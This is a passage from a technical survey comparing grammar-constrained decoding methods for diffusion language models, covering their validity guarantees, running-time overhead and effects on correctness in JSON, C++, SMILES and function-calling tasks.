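| Dream-Coder, one line | 24.9 | 72.6 | 55.5 | 93.3 |
| With DreamOn, one line | 88.7 | 91.0 | 92.1 | 91.6 |
| Dream-Coder, several lines | 5.5 | 27.1 | 43.2 | 69.0 |
| With DreamOn, several lines | 50.2 | 56.9 | 63.8 | 66.6 |

The starting length no longer matters much for single lines, but it still does for longer gaps, where starting with too few masks is worse than starting with too many. *Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes another model that inserts masks as it generates text and can still fill them in any order.

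Neither system includes a grammar check, but a check for such models would have to work differently. In `for ( _ )`, the single mask could become two, which leaves room for both semicolons. LAVE and DINGO assume one token per mask, so they could reject this partial output even though the model can complete it. The intersection method assumes that a hole can hold any amount of text, which would be much closer to the truth here, up to the maximum length (128 tokens in Wu and colleagues' experiments). The model or the decoder would still have to expand the hole. DreamOn deletes only masks, so existing text never changes, as all these checks require.

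### Models that revise their own text

DiffusionGemma does not meet that requirement. It starts from random tokens instead of masks. In each denoising step, the decoder draws a token for every position in the current block, keeps those with the lowest entropy and replaces the others with new random tokens. The next step can change any token, including the ones that were kept. In one example, the model's answer to an arithmetic problem changed from −1 to −15 and then to the correct −25. The text becomes permanent only when the block is finished.

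According to the DiffusionGemma team, rigid formats suit this model especially well because it can settle predictable syntax across the whole block at once. The evidence is two examples, a JSON extraction and a correction to a Python program, which converged in two to three steps, compared with an average of about 12 across benchmarks. Other results in the same report suggest that a rigid format is not enough by itself. A Sudoku grid is also rigid, but before fine-tuning the model took 40.65 steps on average and solved no puzzles. Fine-tuning reduced the average to 10.72 steps and raised the share of puzzles solved to 84.4%. Converged output can also be invalid, because the decoder stops when its predictions are confident and no longer change, whether or not the text parses.

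If the model can revise its tokens, a completability check can be wrong both when it rejects a token and when it accepts one. Suppose the current text is `int main() { return 2; ]`. No filling can repair it, so the check would reject the square bracket, but the model might have replaced it with a brace one step later. If the text ends correctly with a brace, the check would accept it, but the next step might replace the brace. The random tokens are also a problem because they are placeholders that the check has to treat as holes, but they look like ordinary text.

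The decoder could freeze each token once the check has accepted it. The existing methods would then work as before, but the model could no longer correct its mistakes. Alternatively, the decoder could let the model revise freely and apply the grammar only at the end. It would have to constrain the final choice of tokens, because DiffusionGemma's decoder returns the most probable token at every position in the last step, even where it had kept a different token earlier. DINGO's search could do this for a regular language, since it needs only one set of per-position distributions, not the earlier steps. But if the model had settled on an invalid structure by then, the most probable valid string might be a poor one.

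## Whether the check must count the remaining masks, and what each method guarantees

For models that never change a token after placing it, the main technical dispute is whether a grammar check has to count the remaining masks. Mündler and colleagues let a hole hold any amount of text. In their slides, each hole is the regular expression `.*`, which matches every string. But LLaDA and Dream turn each mask into exactly one token, so the intersection method can accept a partial output with too few masks left to complete it.

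In the earlier bracket example, `( □ ) ) )`, the hole has to supply two more opening brackets than closing ones. If every bracket is one token, one mask is too few and two are enough (`((`). Three masks fail because the whole string would have seven brackets, and a balanced string has an even number. Four masks work, for example with `)(((`. The intersection method accepts the partial output in all four cases.

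The same problem occurs with real code and real molecules. Zhang and colleagues point out that the intersection method accepts the closing parenthesis in the C header `for ( _ )`, although one mask is usually too few for both semicolons. In an experiment by Mündler and colleagues, LLaDA was writing a SMILES molecule and had reached `C6CCCC _ ))`, where the one remaining token would have had to open two branches.

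A dead end of this kind leaves the decoder with a mask it cannot fill. It does not lead directly to an invalid output, because when the model proposes a token for the last mask, no holes remain, so the check is exact and rejects any token that would leave the text invalid. After 100 rejections, the decoder either gives up or uses the fallback, which also ignores the number of masks, so its text can be longer than the row it replaces.

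### How often decoding gets stuck

The preprint of August 2025 gives results with and without the fallback, which makes it possible to see how often the decoder needed it. The table shows syntactic validity in percent for 256 tokens and 32 denoising steps:

| Model | C++, no constraint | C++, check only | C++, with fallback | SMILES, no constraint | SMILES, check only | SMILES, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
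| Dream | 40.5 | 58.7 | 99.4 | 67.5 | 93.7 | 99.4 |
| Dream-Coder | 11.0 | 19.0 | 99.2 | 73.1 | 94.9 | 100.0 |
| LLaDA | 13.3 | 36.1 | 99.7 | 58.2 | 91.3 | 100.0 |
| DiffuCoder | 39.2 | 54.7 | 99.7 | 69.3 | 92.2 | 99.2 |

In their conference abstract, Mündler and colleagues describe the method's syntactic correctness as near-perfect. For C++, this is true only with the fallback, which rescued 41% to 80% of all outputs, compared with less than 10% for SMILES.

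Mündler and colleagues attribute most of the failures without the fallback to the assumption about hole length. They do not break the failures down by cause, but the attribution is plausible. The main alternative is that valid tokens existed but the model ranked them too low to propose within 100 attempts, which their measurements suggest is rare.

With the check alone, Dream's C++ validity rose from 20.3% with 16 denoising steps to 74.7% with 64 and 98.2% with 256. With 256 steps the model fills one token per step, and it also reached 98.2% without any constraint. So the dead ends mostly come from filling many positions from one forward pass, which is also what makes diffusion models fast.

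Autoregressive models can similarly run out of room. Mündler and colleagues removed up to three pieces from correct C++ programs and had five such models fill the gaps, with a limit of 256 tokens. With three gaps, validity was 23% to 36% without constraints, 48% to 68% with the check and 83% to 96% with the fallback. In one failure, StarCoder2 filled its gap with a long series of comparisons between school grades until it hit the limit. The remaining errors with the fallback were timeouts, so even the full method guarantees valid text only if it has enough time.

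### Why the intersection method does not count

Mündler and colleagues considered exact counting and rejected it. The automaton would have to track how many tokens each hole has received, and in their experiments this made it so much larger that the method required too much computation to be practical. They give no figures.

An automaton that counts every position in a row of 256 tokens needs 257 states, one before the first position and one after each. If holes can hold any text of any length, only the fixed text needs a chain of states. A partial output with 40 fixed lexemes and four holes might then need about 45. The number of rules in the intersection grammar can grow with the cube of the number of states, so counting positions could multiply the number of rules by about 186.

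Counting would take much less computation with block-wise decoding, because all the masks to count are in the current block of 32 positions and the finished text before it needs only one state per lexeme. With 40 finished lexemes, the automaton would have about 73 states, and the number of rules would grow roughly fourfold.

These estimates still leave out a difficulty, because each mask stands for one token while the grammar is defined over lexemes. A token can be part of a lexeme, contain several lexemes or, if it is a space, contain none. If the vocabulary in the bracket example included `((` as one token, one mask would be enough, and three would also work if they were filled with `((`, `(` and `)`.

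An exact automaton would therefore have to record how far into the current lexeme the text is after each token. If there were 20 possibilities at each of the 257 points, it would have 5,140 states, and the worst-case number of rules would be about 1.5 million times that of the 45-state version. A search that skips unused rules would avoid most of this work, but it has to run again for every proposed token.

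Too few masks are usually a bigger problem than too many. In C++ and JSON, the model can often fill surplus positions with spaces or line breaks, which the grammar ignores. SMILES has no such filler, so too many masks can also be a problem.

Other methods count without this conversion. LAVE's parser reads the sampled tokens as ordinary text. Because their languages are regular, DINGO and the automaton sampler can get the count from the position in the row, and their computation grows only linearly with the row's length.

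Cao and colleagues extend position-by-position counting to nested JSON. Their system, DConstrain, builds a graph with one layer for each token position. Each node records a place in a grammar rule, the stack of structures still open and the fields already written. DConstrain creates only the nodes that the current row can reach, whereas a finite automaton would need a separate state for every combination that could occur. When DConstrain reads the token `}}`, for instance, it closes the inner object, finds the outer one on the stack, and allows the second brace only if the outer object has all its required fields.

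This weakens the case against exact counting, at least for JSON. All outputs on the Berkeley function-calling benchmark satisfied their schemas, with the fields in any order. But Cao and colleagues tested structured output, not programming languages. A row could reach far more stacks in C++, where loops, conditions and function calls can nest freely.

### LAVE against the intersection method

Zhang and colleagues call a constraint reliable if the partial output remains extendable to a valid text after every step. By this standard the intersection method is unreliable, and they argue that LAVE produces more valid outputs because it avoids the dead ends. They ran both methods with 128 denoising steps and blocks of 32 tokens. The table shows syntactic validity in percent, first for the intersection method and then for LAVE:

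| Model | JSON | C++ | SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 94.8 → 99.5 | 86.1 → 90.9 | 94.3 → 98.7 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 94.0 → 99.7 | 89.5 → 91.3 | 93.7 → 96.6 |
| Dream | 94.9 → 99.0 | 87.6 → 96.0 | 95.1 → 99.4 |
| DiffuCoder | 92.1 → 99.6 | 93.8 → 97.0 | 96.4 → 98.8 |

LAVE is ahead in all 12 cases, by 1.8 to 8.4 percentage points. But the comparison depends on whether the intersection method was run with its fallback, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

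They probably ran the intersection method without the fallback. In an example they print, the method stops with one mask left in a C++ program that still needs a variable name, a closing parenthesis and a semicolon, which is the kind of gap the fallback is meant to fill. The scores in the table, 94.9% on JSON, 87.6% on C++ and 95.1% on SMILES, are also close to the 94.0%, 90.7% and 95.8% that Mündler and colleagues measured without the fallback, using Dream and 128 steps. With the fallback, Mündler and colleagues measured 100% on all three. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two sets of experiments differ in their C++ grammars and their use of blocks.

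If the fallback was missing, the table compares a method that can recover from dead ends with one that can't. LAVE without its recovery step is a fairer comparison. It scored within about a point of the intersection method on JSON with both LLaDA and Dream, and on C++ with LLaDA. It was clearly ahead only on C++ with Dream, at 92.7% against 87.6%. This version of LAVE also drops the constraint after five consecutive rejections, which may hide some of the benefit of counting. Still, much of LAVE's lead at 128 steps seems to come from recovery.

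With fewer steps the gap is much larger. Both teams tested Dream on the same 272 JSON problems with different numbers of steps, and their unconstrained results were similar, so it is reasonable to put the figures side by side:

| Denoising steps | No constraint (Mündler / Zhang) | Intersection method, check only | LAVE with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 / 7.8 | 24.4 | 76.3 |
| 32 | 22.4 / 21.0 | 44.9 | 91.7 |
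| 64 | 67.4 / 63.6 | 73.2 | 97.2 |
| 128 | 90.2 / 86.8 | 94.0 | 99.0 |
| 256 | 95.2 / 97.4 | 98.2 | 100.0 |

LAVE scores 52 points higher than the check alone at 16 steps. Counting, recovery and block-wise decoding may all contribute to this gap, but the figures cannot separate their effects. The intersection method with its fallback reached 100% syntactic validity at every step count, beating LAVE on that measure. Its drawback is that the fallback inserts text the model did not generate.

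### Where LAVE stops counting

LAVE counts only the masks before the last filled token and treats the room after it as unlimited. Suppose the last filled token in a C++ program is `return`, three braces are open and only two masks remain. LAVE accepts this output as extendable because the braces could close later. The model can then fill the two masks with `x;` or with more of the expression, and either way the row ends with the braces still open.

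The two methods therefore fail differently when the last token leaves the program unfinished. The intersection method requires a complete text once the last mask is filled, so it rejects the token and gets stuck. LAVE accepts the token because the text is still a valid beginning, and returns the unfinished program. Its recovery step doesn't help because it responds only to rejected proposals, and here there may be none.

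LAVE's outputs can also run into the length limit without repetition. Zhang and colleagues mention that Java programs tend to be long and sometimes don't fit into 256 tokens. LAVE's validity was 90.9% to 93.3% on Java and 89.3% to 96.5% on Go. With ten attempts per problem, the model produced at least one valid output for 94.5% to 95.7% of the Java problems and 97.0% to 99.4% of the Go problems. The lower Java rates after ten attempts fit this explanation, because trying again can avoid a repetition but doesn't help when the program is too long for the limit.

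Ordinary left-to-right checking has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues also tested two autoregressive models on C++ with LLGuidance, an established grammar tool. Llama-3-8B produced valid code in 94.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 98.6%. With LAVE and one token per step, LLaDA reached 99.4% and Dream 98.8%. LAVE's guarantee is thus about as strong as the one programmers already accept for autoregressive models, but weaker than a guarantee that every output will be valid.

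### Guarantees within a finite budget

Dang and Ermon object that neither the intersection method nor LAVE guarantees a valid output within a finite number of samples. Both sample from the model until it produces an acceptable token, which may happen very rarely.

The 19.0% for Dream-Coder shows that the objection is right about the intersection method without its fallback. The fallback answers the objection by no longer relying on the model. Jin and Han speed up the same test and use the same fallback once rejections over the whole decoding process exceed a fixed budget. They argue that a valid completion must then exist because the decoder has verified every accepted token. This is correct if the completion can be longer than the remaining masks allow. A few extra tokens may not matter to a program that needs valid JSON, but a decoder that has to return exactly 256 tokens can't use a completion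 that doesn't fit.

LAVE's recovery step guarantees that decoding ends, but the result can still be incomplete. After five consecutive rejections, the step fills at least one mask, so a row of 256 masks can cause at most 1,280 rejections before it is full. A time limit can also stop decoding before then. In the function-calling tests by Cao and colleagues, optimised versions of LAVE and of Jin and Han's method both completed a smaller share of cases than DConstrain.

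The automaton sampler needs no such recovery, because each draw is already a valid string of exactly the required length. This requires at least one valid string of that length to exist, which an automaton can usually ensure by allowing end-of-text markers after a short answer. If even the shortest valid string is too long, the total probability of valid strings is zero and the sampler cannot draw one. On the live part of the Berkeley benchmark, the share of Dream's Python-format function calls that satisfied the required structure rose from 36.0% without constraints to 100% with the sampler.

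This stronger guarantee covers fewer languages. Dang and Ermon acknowledge that their method does not handle context-free grammars, so it cannot replace the methods they criticise for C++. Even for JSON, the automaton may exclude outputs that the schema allows. Cao and colleagues prove that an object with k required fields in any order needs a DFA with at least 2ᵏ states, or more than a million for 20 fields. A context-free grammar also grows exponentially with k. Earlier exact methods therefore fix the order of the fields, which excludes valid outputs. DConstrain needs only k bits to record which fields have appeared. It could prepare every schema in the Berkeley benchmark for any field order, while an optimised finite-state system could prepare 71.3% to 85.8%.

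The methods also differ in which valid text they return. The method of Suresh and colleagues finds the most probable combination of tokens. Cao and colleagues point out that a completability check shows only that some valid continuation exists. It does not find the most probable combination or sample combinations in proportion to their probability.

The table sets out the guarantees, assuming that the grammar or automaton describes the target language correctly and that decoding has enough time:

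| Method | Languages | What it guarantees | Assumption about length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection method, check only | Context-free | Any finished output is valid, but decoding may get stuck | A hole can hold any amount of text |
| Intersection method with fallback | Context-free | Every output is valid, but the model may not have chosen all of it | The output can need more tokens than there are masks |
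| LAVE | Context-free | The text up to the last filled token can always be extended to a valid text, but the output may be unfinished | Exactly one token per mask up to the last filled token; unlimited room after it |
| Forced left-to-right order | Context-free | The text so far can always be extended to a valid text, but the output may be unfinished | Unlimited room at the end |
| DINGO | Regular | Each block is the most probable valid choice for the positions filled in that step, but the output may be unfinished | Exactly one token per mask within the block; unlimited room after it |
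| Automaton sampler | Regular | Every output is valid; with a DFA, each step samples exactly from the model's prediction restricted to valid strings | Exactly one token per mask in the whole output |
| DConstrain | JSON schemas, including nested objects and fields in any order | The tokens in the current window are jointly valid, and are either the most probable choice or an exact sample | Exactly one token per mask in the window; later windows may continue the text |
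| Fixed template | Formats with a known structure | Only the text written in advance is certain to be correct | The user or the decoder sets the length of each gap |

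## What the checks cost in running time

A guarantee is less useful if enforcing it cancels out the speed of a diffusion model. Published measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found that LAVE made JSON output take 3% longer on average. When Cao and colleagues ran their optimised version of LAVE on a newer model, each token took up to 241% longer on the same kind of output. Both figures can be right because overhead is the time a constraint adds divided by the time the model needs without it, so the same check has ten times the overhead on a model that runs ten times as fast.

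### How long one check takes

The clearest measurements of a check on its own come from left-to-right models. Mündler and colleagues had five of them fill gaps in C++ programs and recorded the median time that the intersection method added per token:

| Model | One gap | Three gaps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 3.6 ms (158%) | 11.8 ms (557%) |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 3.0 ms (58%) | 7.7 ms (153%) |
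| StarCoder2 7B | 3.3 ms (59%) | 9.7 ms (190%) |
| CodeGemma 7B | 3.1 ms (47%) | 6.4 ms (99%) |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 3.1 ms (13%) | 6.5 ms (28%) |

With one gap, the check takes a little over 3 milliseconds for every model. The percentage overhead differs by a factor of 12 between models only because a model with 33 billion parameters takes about ten times as long per token as one with 1.3 billion. Averaged over the five models, the overhead rises from 67% with one gap to 205% with three, because more gaps and longer stretches of fixed text both make the intersection slower to search.

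The overhead was lower on diffusion models. Mündler and colleagues report 30% per completion, with 32 denoising steps for 256 tokens. They call this figure both a median and an average, but it is closer to the average. Across their 12 combinations of model and task, the mean is about 27% and the median about 6%. C++ accounts for nearly all of the average overhead. SMILES took at most 2% longer and JSON at most 20%, while C++ ranged from 19% faster with LLaDA to 190% slower with Dream-Coder.

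The speed-up with LLaDA occurred because the decoder abandoned many of these programs after 100 rejections, skipping their remaining model runs. But Dream-Coder got stuck even more often and was the slowest of all. Before the decoder stops, it has made 100 failed checks, which usually take longer than successful ones. Whether an abandoned program takes more or less time than a normal one probably depends on how soon the decoder gets stuck.

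The relative overhead also depends on the number of denoising steps. With Dream on C++, it fell from 107% at 16 steps to 9% at 256, as the model's own running time rose from roughly 1.6 to 9 seconds and the added time fell from 1.7 to 0.8 seconds. The decoder checks tokens one at a time however many it takes from each model run, so a full row needs at least 256 checks at either setting. Fewer steps also cause more rejections, which probably explains why the added time was higher at 16 steps. LAVE's overhead on JSON fell from 62% at 16 steps to 1% at 256.

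### LAVE and the forced order

Zhang and colleagues timed three methods on the same machines, with 128 steps. The table gives the average time over four models as a multiple of the unconstrained time. (The C++ row is calculated from the times for the individual models.)

| Language | Intersection method | LAVE | Forced left-to-right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.65 |
| C++ | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.58 |
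| Java | not tested | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Go | not tested | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| SMILES | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.96 |

The LAVE paper describes the method's overhead as negligible in most settings. That is fair for JSON, Java and Go but not for C++. The paper's C++ example is LLaDA, which took 9% longer with LAVE. Dream was 3% faster, but LLaDA-1.5 took 40% longer and DiffuCoder 65% longer. Across all four models, LAVE was slower than the intersection method on C++, but it was slightly faster when DiffuCoder is excluded.

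On SMILES, LAVE took less than half as long as unconstrained decoding. A molecule is short, but an unconstrained model often adds an explanation in English, which the grammar forbids. The decoder in these tests filled the rest of the row as soon as the model wrote an end-of-text marker, so shorter answers needed fewer model runs. Shorter answers can't account for the whole speedup, because the intersection method also forbids the added English, yet it was about as fast as unconstrained decoding with three models and much slower with Dream.

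The forced order uses the simplest check but was the slowest method on JSON, taking 1.65 times as long as unconstrained decoding. Zhang and colleagues don't break down the extra time. Some of it plausibly comes from committing only one token per model run, which requires more runs, and some from outputs that repeat themselves up to the length limit, which prevent decoding from stopping early.

### Automata on the graphics processor

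Dang and Ermon, whose sampler runs mostly on the graphics processor, timed Dream on 200 function-calling examples with a single Nvidia A6000. Without constraints, one example took 24.3 seconds. The sequential version of their sampler took 51.9 seconds (114% more) and the tree version 25.4 seconds (4% more).

With four examples in a batch, the sequential version's overhead drops to about 30%, while the tree's rises to about 7%. This makes sense if the sequential version spends most of its time waiting for small calculations to start, since the examples in a batch can share that wait. The tree already keeps the processor busy, so its extra arithmetic has to share the processor with the model's.

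The 4% is lower than nearly every other figure so far, but it represents 1.1 seconds per output. The intersection method also added 1.1 seconds when Dream wrote C++, but that was a 36% increase because the unconstrained run took only about 3 seconds. These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests differ in almost everything that affects the ratio. Zhang and colleagues used a server with eight A100 GPUs and 56 CPU cores for parsing, while Mündler and colleagues don't name their hardware. The step counts and languages also differ, and only some of the runs stopped early.

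### The same methods on a fast server

Cao and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, since they ran four methods on the same function-calling tasks. They used SGLang for LLaDA2.2 and vLLM for DiffusionGemma. Both are open-source programs for serving language models to many users. The table gives the extra time per token, on cases that unconstrained decoding, LAVE, DConstrain and Jin and Han's method all completed:

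| Method | LLaDA2.2, fixed field order | LLaDA2.2, any order | DiffusionGemma, fixed order | DiffusionGemma, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DConstrain | 70% | 54% | 27% | 50% |
| LAVE | 241% | 140% | 2,056% | 1,570% |
| DINGO | 711% | not in this comparison | 578% | not in this comparison |
| Jin and Han | 2,918% | 1,926% | 3,724% | 2,529% |

The team that developed DConstrain also wrote and tuned the versions of the other three methods. Jin and Han designed their method for speed, so it may have come last partly because of the team's implementation. Still, even the fastest method adds at least 27% to running time, while the earlier papers reported single-digit percentage overheads.

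Server speed explains most of the difference for LAVE. Without constraints, LLaDA2.2 generated 754 tokens a second, or one every 1.3 milliseconds. LAVE raised the time per token to 4.5 milliseconds, an increase of about 3.2. In the JSON tests by Zhang and colleagues, the unconstrained models took about 9 seconds for 256 positions, or 35 milliseconds per position, so an extra 3.2 milliseconds would be an overhead of 9%. Only part of the added time is parsing, because LAVE also produced fewer tokens per model run (4.7 instead of 7.4) and so needed more runs.

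DConstrain is faster partly because it does much of its work during the model's forward pass. Working out which parser states the row can reach doesn't require the model's probabilities, so CPU cores can do it while the pass runs. In every setting that Cao and colleagues plotted, at least 94% of the calls that prepare these state transitions finished within the average time of a forward pass. By their description, DINGO starts this work only after the pass ends. DConstrain also groups tokens that have the same effect on the grammar, such as the many ordinary words that can continue a text value. Without the grouping, choosing the tokens took 25 milliseconds per model run instead of 3.7.

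Allowing the fields in any order reduces rejections but enlarges the automaton. This shortened LAVE's running time and lengthened DINGO's. On the cases that both DINGO and DConstrain could handle, switching from a fixed order to any order raised DINGO's search time per model run from 32 to 74 milliseconds with LLaDA2.2, and from 0.2 to 3.2 seconds with DiffusionGemma, whose blocks are eight times as long.

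### Preparing a new schema

Most of these figures leave out the time spent preparing the grammar before decoding starts. This hardly matters for C++, because a programmer prepares the grammar once and uses it for every program. It matters more for function calls, because each application has its own schemas and may change them from one request to the next.

Cao and colleagues measured this preparation separately, with a limit of three minutes per schema. With LLaDA2.2's vocabulary, DINGO's original compiler took a median of 54 seconds per schema on the Berkeley function-calling benchmark and failed to finish about one schema in ten. Their optimised version of the compiler took 2.2 seconds, and DConstrain took 0.6. On ComplexFuncBench, another function-calling benchmark, the original compiler finished only 35% of the schemas.

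Even 0.6 seconds is noticeable on a fast server. DConstrain writes about 440 tokens a second with LLaDA2.2, so it could write roughly 260 tokens in that time, more than many function calls contain. A server can store the result and reuse it, which helps an application that sends the same schema thousands of times but not one that generates a new schema for each request. On JSONSchemaBench, a more varied collection, DConstrain's median was also 0.6 seconds, but one in twenty successful schemas took more than 14 seconds.

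### Slow cases and large batches

Averages and medians may not reveal very slow runs. Mündler and colleagues, who stopped any run after 300 seconds, report a median overhead of 0% for Dream on SMILES. Zhang and colleagues ran the same method on the same model and task and found an average of 19.6 seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds without constraints. A few very slow runs could produce both results, although the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

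Cao and colleagues calculated speed only from completed runs, so the server comparison omits the worst cases. LAVE failed to complete 9% of the fixed-order cases with DiffusionGemma, and Jin and Han's method failed to complete 19%.

Dang and Ermon tested batches of up to four requests, but a commercial server may process dozens together. A graphics processor can share much of a model run between requests, but each request has its own partial output to check. If the checks run on ordinary processor cores, their share of the total time should therefore grow with the batch size. If all requests in a batch advance together, a request with repeated rejections also delays the others. SGLang by default lets each request leave the batch when its block is finished, which should limit these delays.

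### What serving systems offer

Constrained output is a standard feature for autoregressive models. SGLang and vLLM both include XGrammar-2, and according to MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), the original XGrammar already guaranteed correct structure with near-zero overhead. XGrammar has an easier task than a method that chooses several tokens jointly, because it handles one finished prefix at a time and can prepare most of the list of permitted tokens in advance. The joint method has to compute which parser state each candidate would lead to from many possible starting states.

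Support for diffusion models is much more limited. SGLang has had a framework for them since December 2025, and LMSYS's *Power Up Diffusion LLMs* (2025) emphasises that users can write their own decoding algorithms for it. These could include a grammar check, but users would have to add it themselves. SGLang's documentation page *diffusion language models* explicitly rules out constrained decoding for Nvidia's Nemotron Labs Diffusion in block-diffusion mode. It lists LLaDA2.0, SDAR and DiffusionGemma as supported models but doesn't mention constrained output for any of them. The tests by Cao and colleagues show that both SGLang and vLLM can run constrained decoding for diffusion models, but those were research integrations. Nemotron can also run autoregressively in SGLang, where the listed restriction doesn't apply, but it then loses parallel decoding.

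Inception's *Structured Outputs* explains how developers can restrict its commercial diffusion model, Mercury 2, to a JSON schema. Inception promises strictly typed responses that a program can parse, but a developer can't tell from a valid response whether Inception used an automaton, a completability check or repeated attempts, or how much of the wait was spent enforcing the constraint.

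## What constraints do to the quality of the output

Text that parses can still be wrong. When Dream generated JSON files in 32 denoising steps without a constraint, 7.4% were correct. The intersection method with its fallback made every file valid but raised the share of correct files to only 14.3%. LAVE raised it to 32.2%, although slightly fewer of its files were valid.

A C++ program counts as correct only if it passes all its test cases, and a JSON file only if it contains exactly the same data as the reference answer.

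### Valid but wrong

The table gives the results of Mündler and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues for Dream on the 272 JSON problems with 32 steps. The last column divides the correct files by the valid ones:

| Method | Valid | Correct | Correct among valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint (intersection experiments) | 22.4% | 7.4% | 33% |
| Intersection method, check only | 44.9% | 11.4% | 25% |
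| Intersection method with fallback | 100% | 14.3% | 14% |
| No constraint (LAVE experiments) | 21.0% | 7.4% | 35% |
| LAVE | 91.7% | 32.2% | 35% |

LAVE produced more than four times as many valid files, and the share of valid files that were correct stayed the same. The fallback made about 150 of the 272 files valid, but only about 8 of those were correct.

The fallback does so badly because a grammar specifies the structure of an answer but not its content. A JSON schema can require a closing brace or a field called `name`, but it allows any string as that field's value. Only the model processes the text that contains the right one. The few files that the fallback got right were probably missing only punctuation.

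Across all the models and tasks that Mündler and colleagues tried, the check alone raised validity by an average of 19 percentage points and correctness by 1.9. The fallback then added about 30 points of validity but only 0.3 of correctness. For Dream-Coder's C++ programs, it added 80 points of validity and 0.3 of correctness, which is about one program in 300. Left-to-right models gained just as little correctness. When DeepSeek Coder 6.7B filled three gaps in a program, the fallback raised validity from 64.9% to 94.6%, but the share of programs that passed their tests stayed at 13.5%.

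LAVE also has to recover when the model gets stuck, but it inserts tokens drawn from the model's predictions. With Dream on JSON at 128 steps, this recovery raised validity by 4.2 points and correctness by 2.6. At the same number of steps, the grammar-based fallback raised validity by 6 points but did not raise correctness. The two experiments differ in other ways, such as the use of blocks, but text from the model seems much more likely to produce a correct answer than text from the grammar.

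A decoder can satisfy a C++ grammar by putting all of a function's code inside a comment. The function is valid C++, but it fails its tests because the compiler ignores comments. Mündler and colleagues therefore banned multi-line comments from C++ function bodies.

Even without such loopholes, validity and correctness can move in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues forced DiffuCoder to write C++ from left to right, validity rose by 14 points and correctness fell from 37.2% to 35.2%. LAVE raised the same model's validity by 17 points but its correctness by only 0.9 points, so most of the programs it repaired still failed their tests. In the extreme case, SMILES, LAVE made nearly all the molecules valid, but none of the four models wrote one that matched its description.

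### How much damage a constraint can repair

The number of denoising steps affects correctness more than any of the constraints do. The table shows the percentage of correct JSON files that Dream generated and the average time per file. The times and the first two columns of results come from Zhang and colleagues. The fallback column comes from Mündler and colleagues, whose unconstrained results were nearly identical to Zhang and colleagues'.

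| Steps | Tokens per step | No constraint | LAVE | Intersection with fallback | Time, no constraint | Time, LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 1.1 | 20.4 | 3.4 | 1.98 s | 3.21 s |
| 32 | 8 | 7.4 | 32.2 | 14.3 | 2.92 s | 3.76 s |
| 64 | 4 | 40.4 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 4.56 s | 5.48 s |
| 128 | 2 | 49.8 | 54.4 | 51.5 | 8.62 s | 9.73 s |
| 256 | 1 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 15.88 s | 16.02 s |

When the model fills in one token per step, the constraints make no difference to correctness. LAVE improves correctness more as the number of steps falls, by up to 24.8 points at 32 steps. This suggests that constraints mainly correct errors caused by filling many positions at once.

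Constraints recover only part of the quality lost by decoding in fewer steps. The unconstrained model scores 53.7 points lower at 16 steps than at 256, and LAVE recovers only about a third of that loss. It recovers about half of the loss at 32 steps and nearly all of it at 128. Tokens can clash without breaking the grammar. For example, if a name could be either `Anna Lee` or `Lee Anna`, a model that fills both positions separately may write `Anna Anna`, which is a valid JSON string.

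LAVE best balances speed and correctness at 128 steps, where it gets 54.4% of the files right in 9.73 seconds. The unconstrained model needs 256 steps and 15.88 seconds to get 54.8% right. The difference is one file in 272, well within the variation between runs, and LAVE takes 39% less time. It therefore makes sense to use the constraint to halve the number of steps when the goal is correct JSON from Dream. Reducing the steps much further loses too much correctness for the time saved. With 32 steps, LAVE gets 32.2% right in 3.76 seconds, while the unconstrained model gets 40.4% right with 0.8 seconds more.

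For C++, the evidence is mixed. At 128 steps, Dream solved 25.6% of the problems without a constraint and 33.5% with LAVE. With one token per step, it solved 37.8% without a constraint and 39.0% with one, so LAVE again made up for much of the loss from using fewer steps. In the experiments of Mündler and colleagues, however, the unconstrained model solved 24.5% at 128 steps and 34.1% at 256. The intersection method recovered none of this difference at 128 steps, where the model solved 24.1% with the fallback.

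Some formatting errors are ordinary mistakes rather than clashes between tokens filled in parallel, so constraints can help even when the model fills one token per step. At that setting, LLaDA's JSON still improved from 50.0% to 54.0%, because almost 9% of its unconstrained files were invalid, though the gains for Dream's JSON disappeared. Left-to-right models, which always write one token at a time, also gained a little, with Llama-3-8B rising from 55.2% to 56.3%.

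### Formats that the model does not know well

JSON is common in the training data of language models, and constraints can help far more with rarer formats. Dang and Ermon had Dream write function calls in two notations, JSON and a Python style such as `[get_weather(location="NYC")]`. They also tested Dream on Spider, which has questions to answer with SQL queries; GSM-Symbolic, which has school maths problems with variables in place of numbers; and small Sudoku puzzles.

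They ran each test at two temperatures. Temperature sets how random the choice of tokens is: at 0 the decoder always takes the most probable option, and at 1 it draws tokens with exactly the probabilities that the model gives them. All figures in the table are percentages for Dream, and "with" means with the automaton sampler, which always satisfies the constraint:

| Task | Valid without, temp. 0 | Correct without, temp. 0 | Correct with, temp. 0 | Correct without, temp. 1 | Correct with, temp. 1 |
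|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, Python (live set) | 36.0 | 22.4 | 69.7 | 2.8 | 67.8 |
| Function calls, JSON (live set) | 86.7 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 22.3 | 69.0 |
| Sudoku, 4×4 | 38.0 | 36.4 | 92.4 | 4.7 | 91.9 |
| SQL (Spider) | 72.2 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 15.5 | 52.1 |
| Maths (GSM-Symbolic) | 80.2 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 15.0 | 38.0 |

At temperature 0, the constraint more than triples the number of correct Python-style calls. Dream does much worse in Python than in JSON without the constraint, but the gap shrinks to less than 2 points with it. Dang and Ermon conclude that the model can identify the right function and makes mistakes only in writing the call. In one of their examples, Dream named an argument `ddirected_by` instead of `directed_by`, and in another it wrote `PerPage` where the function expected `perPage`. A decoder that corrects such an error usually produces the right call.

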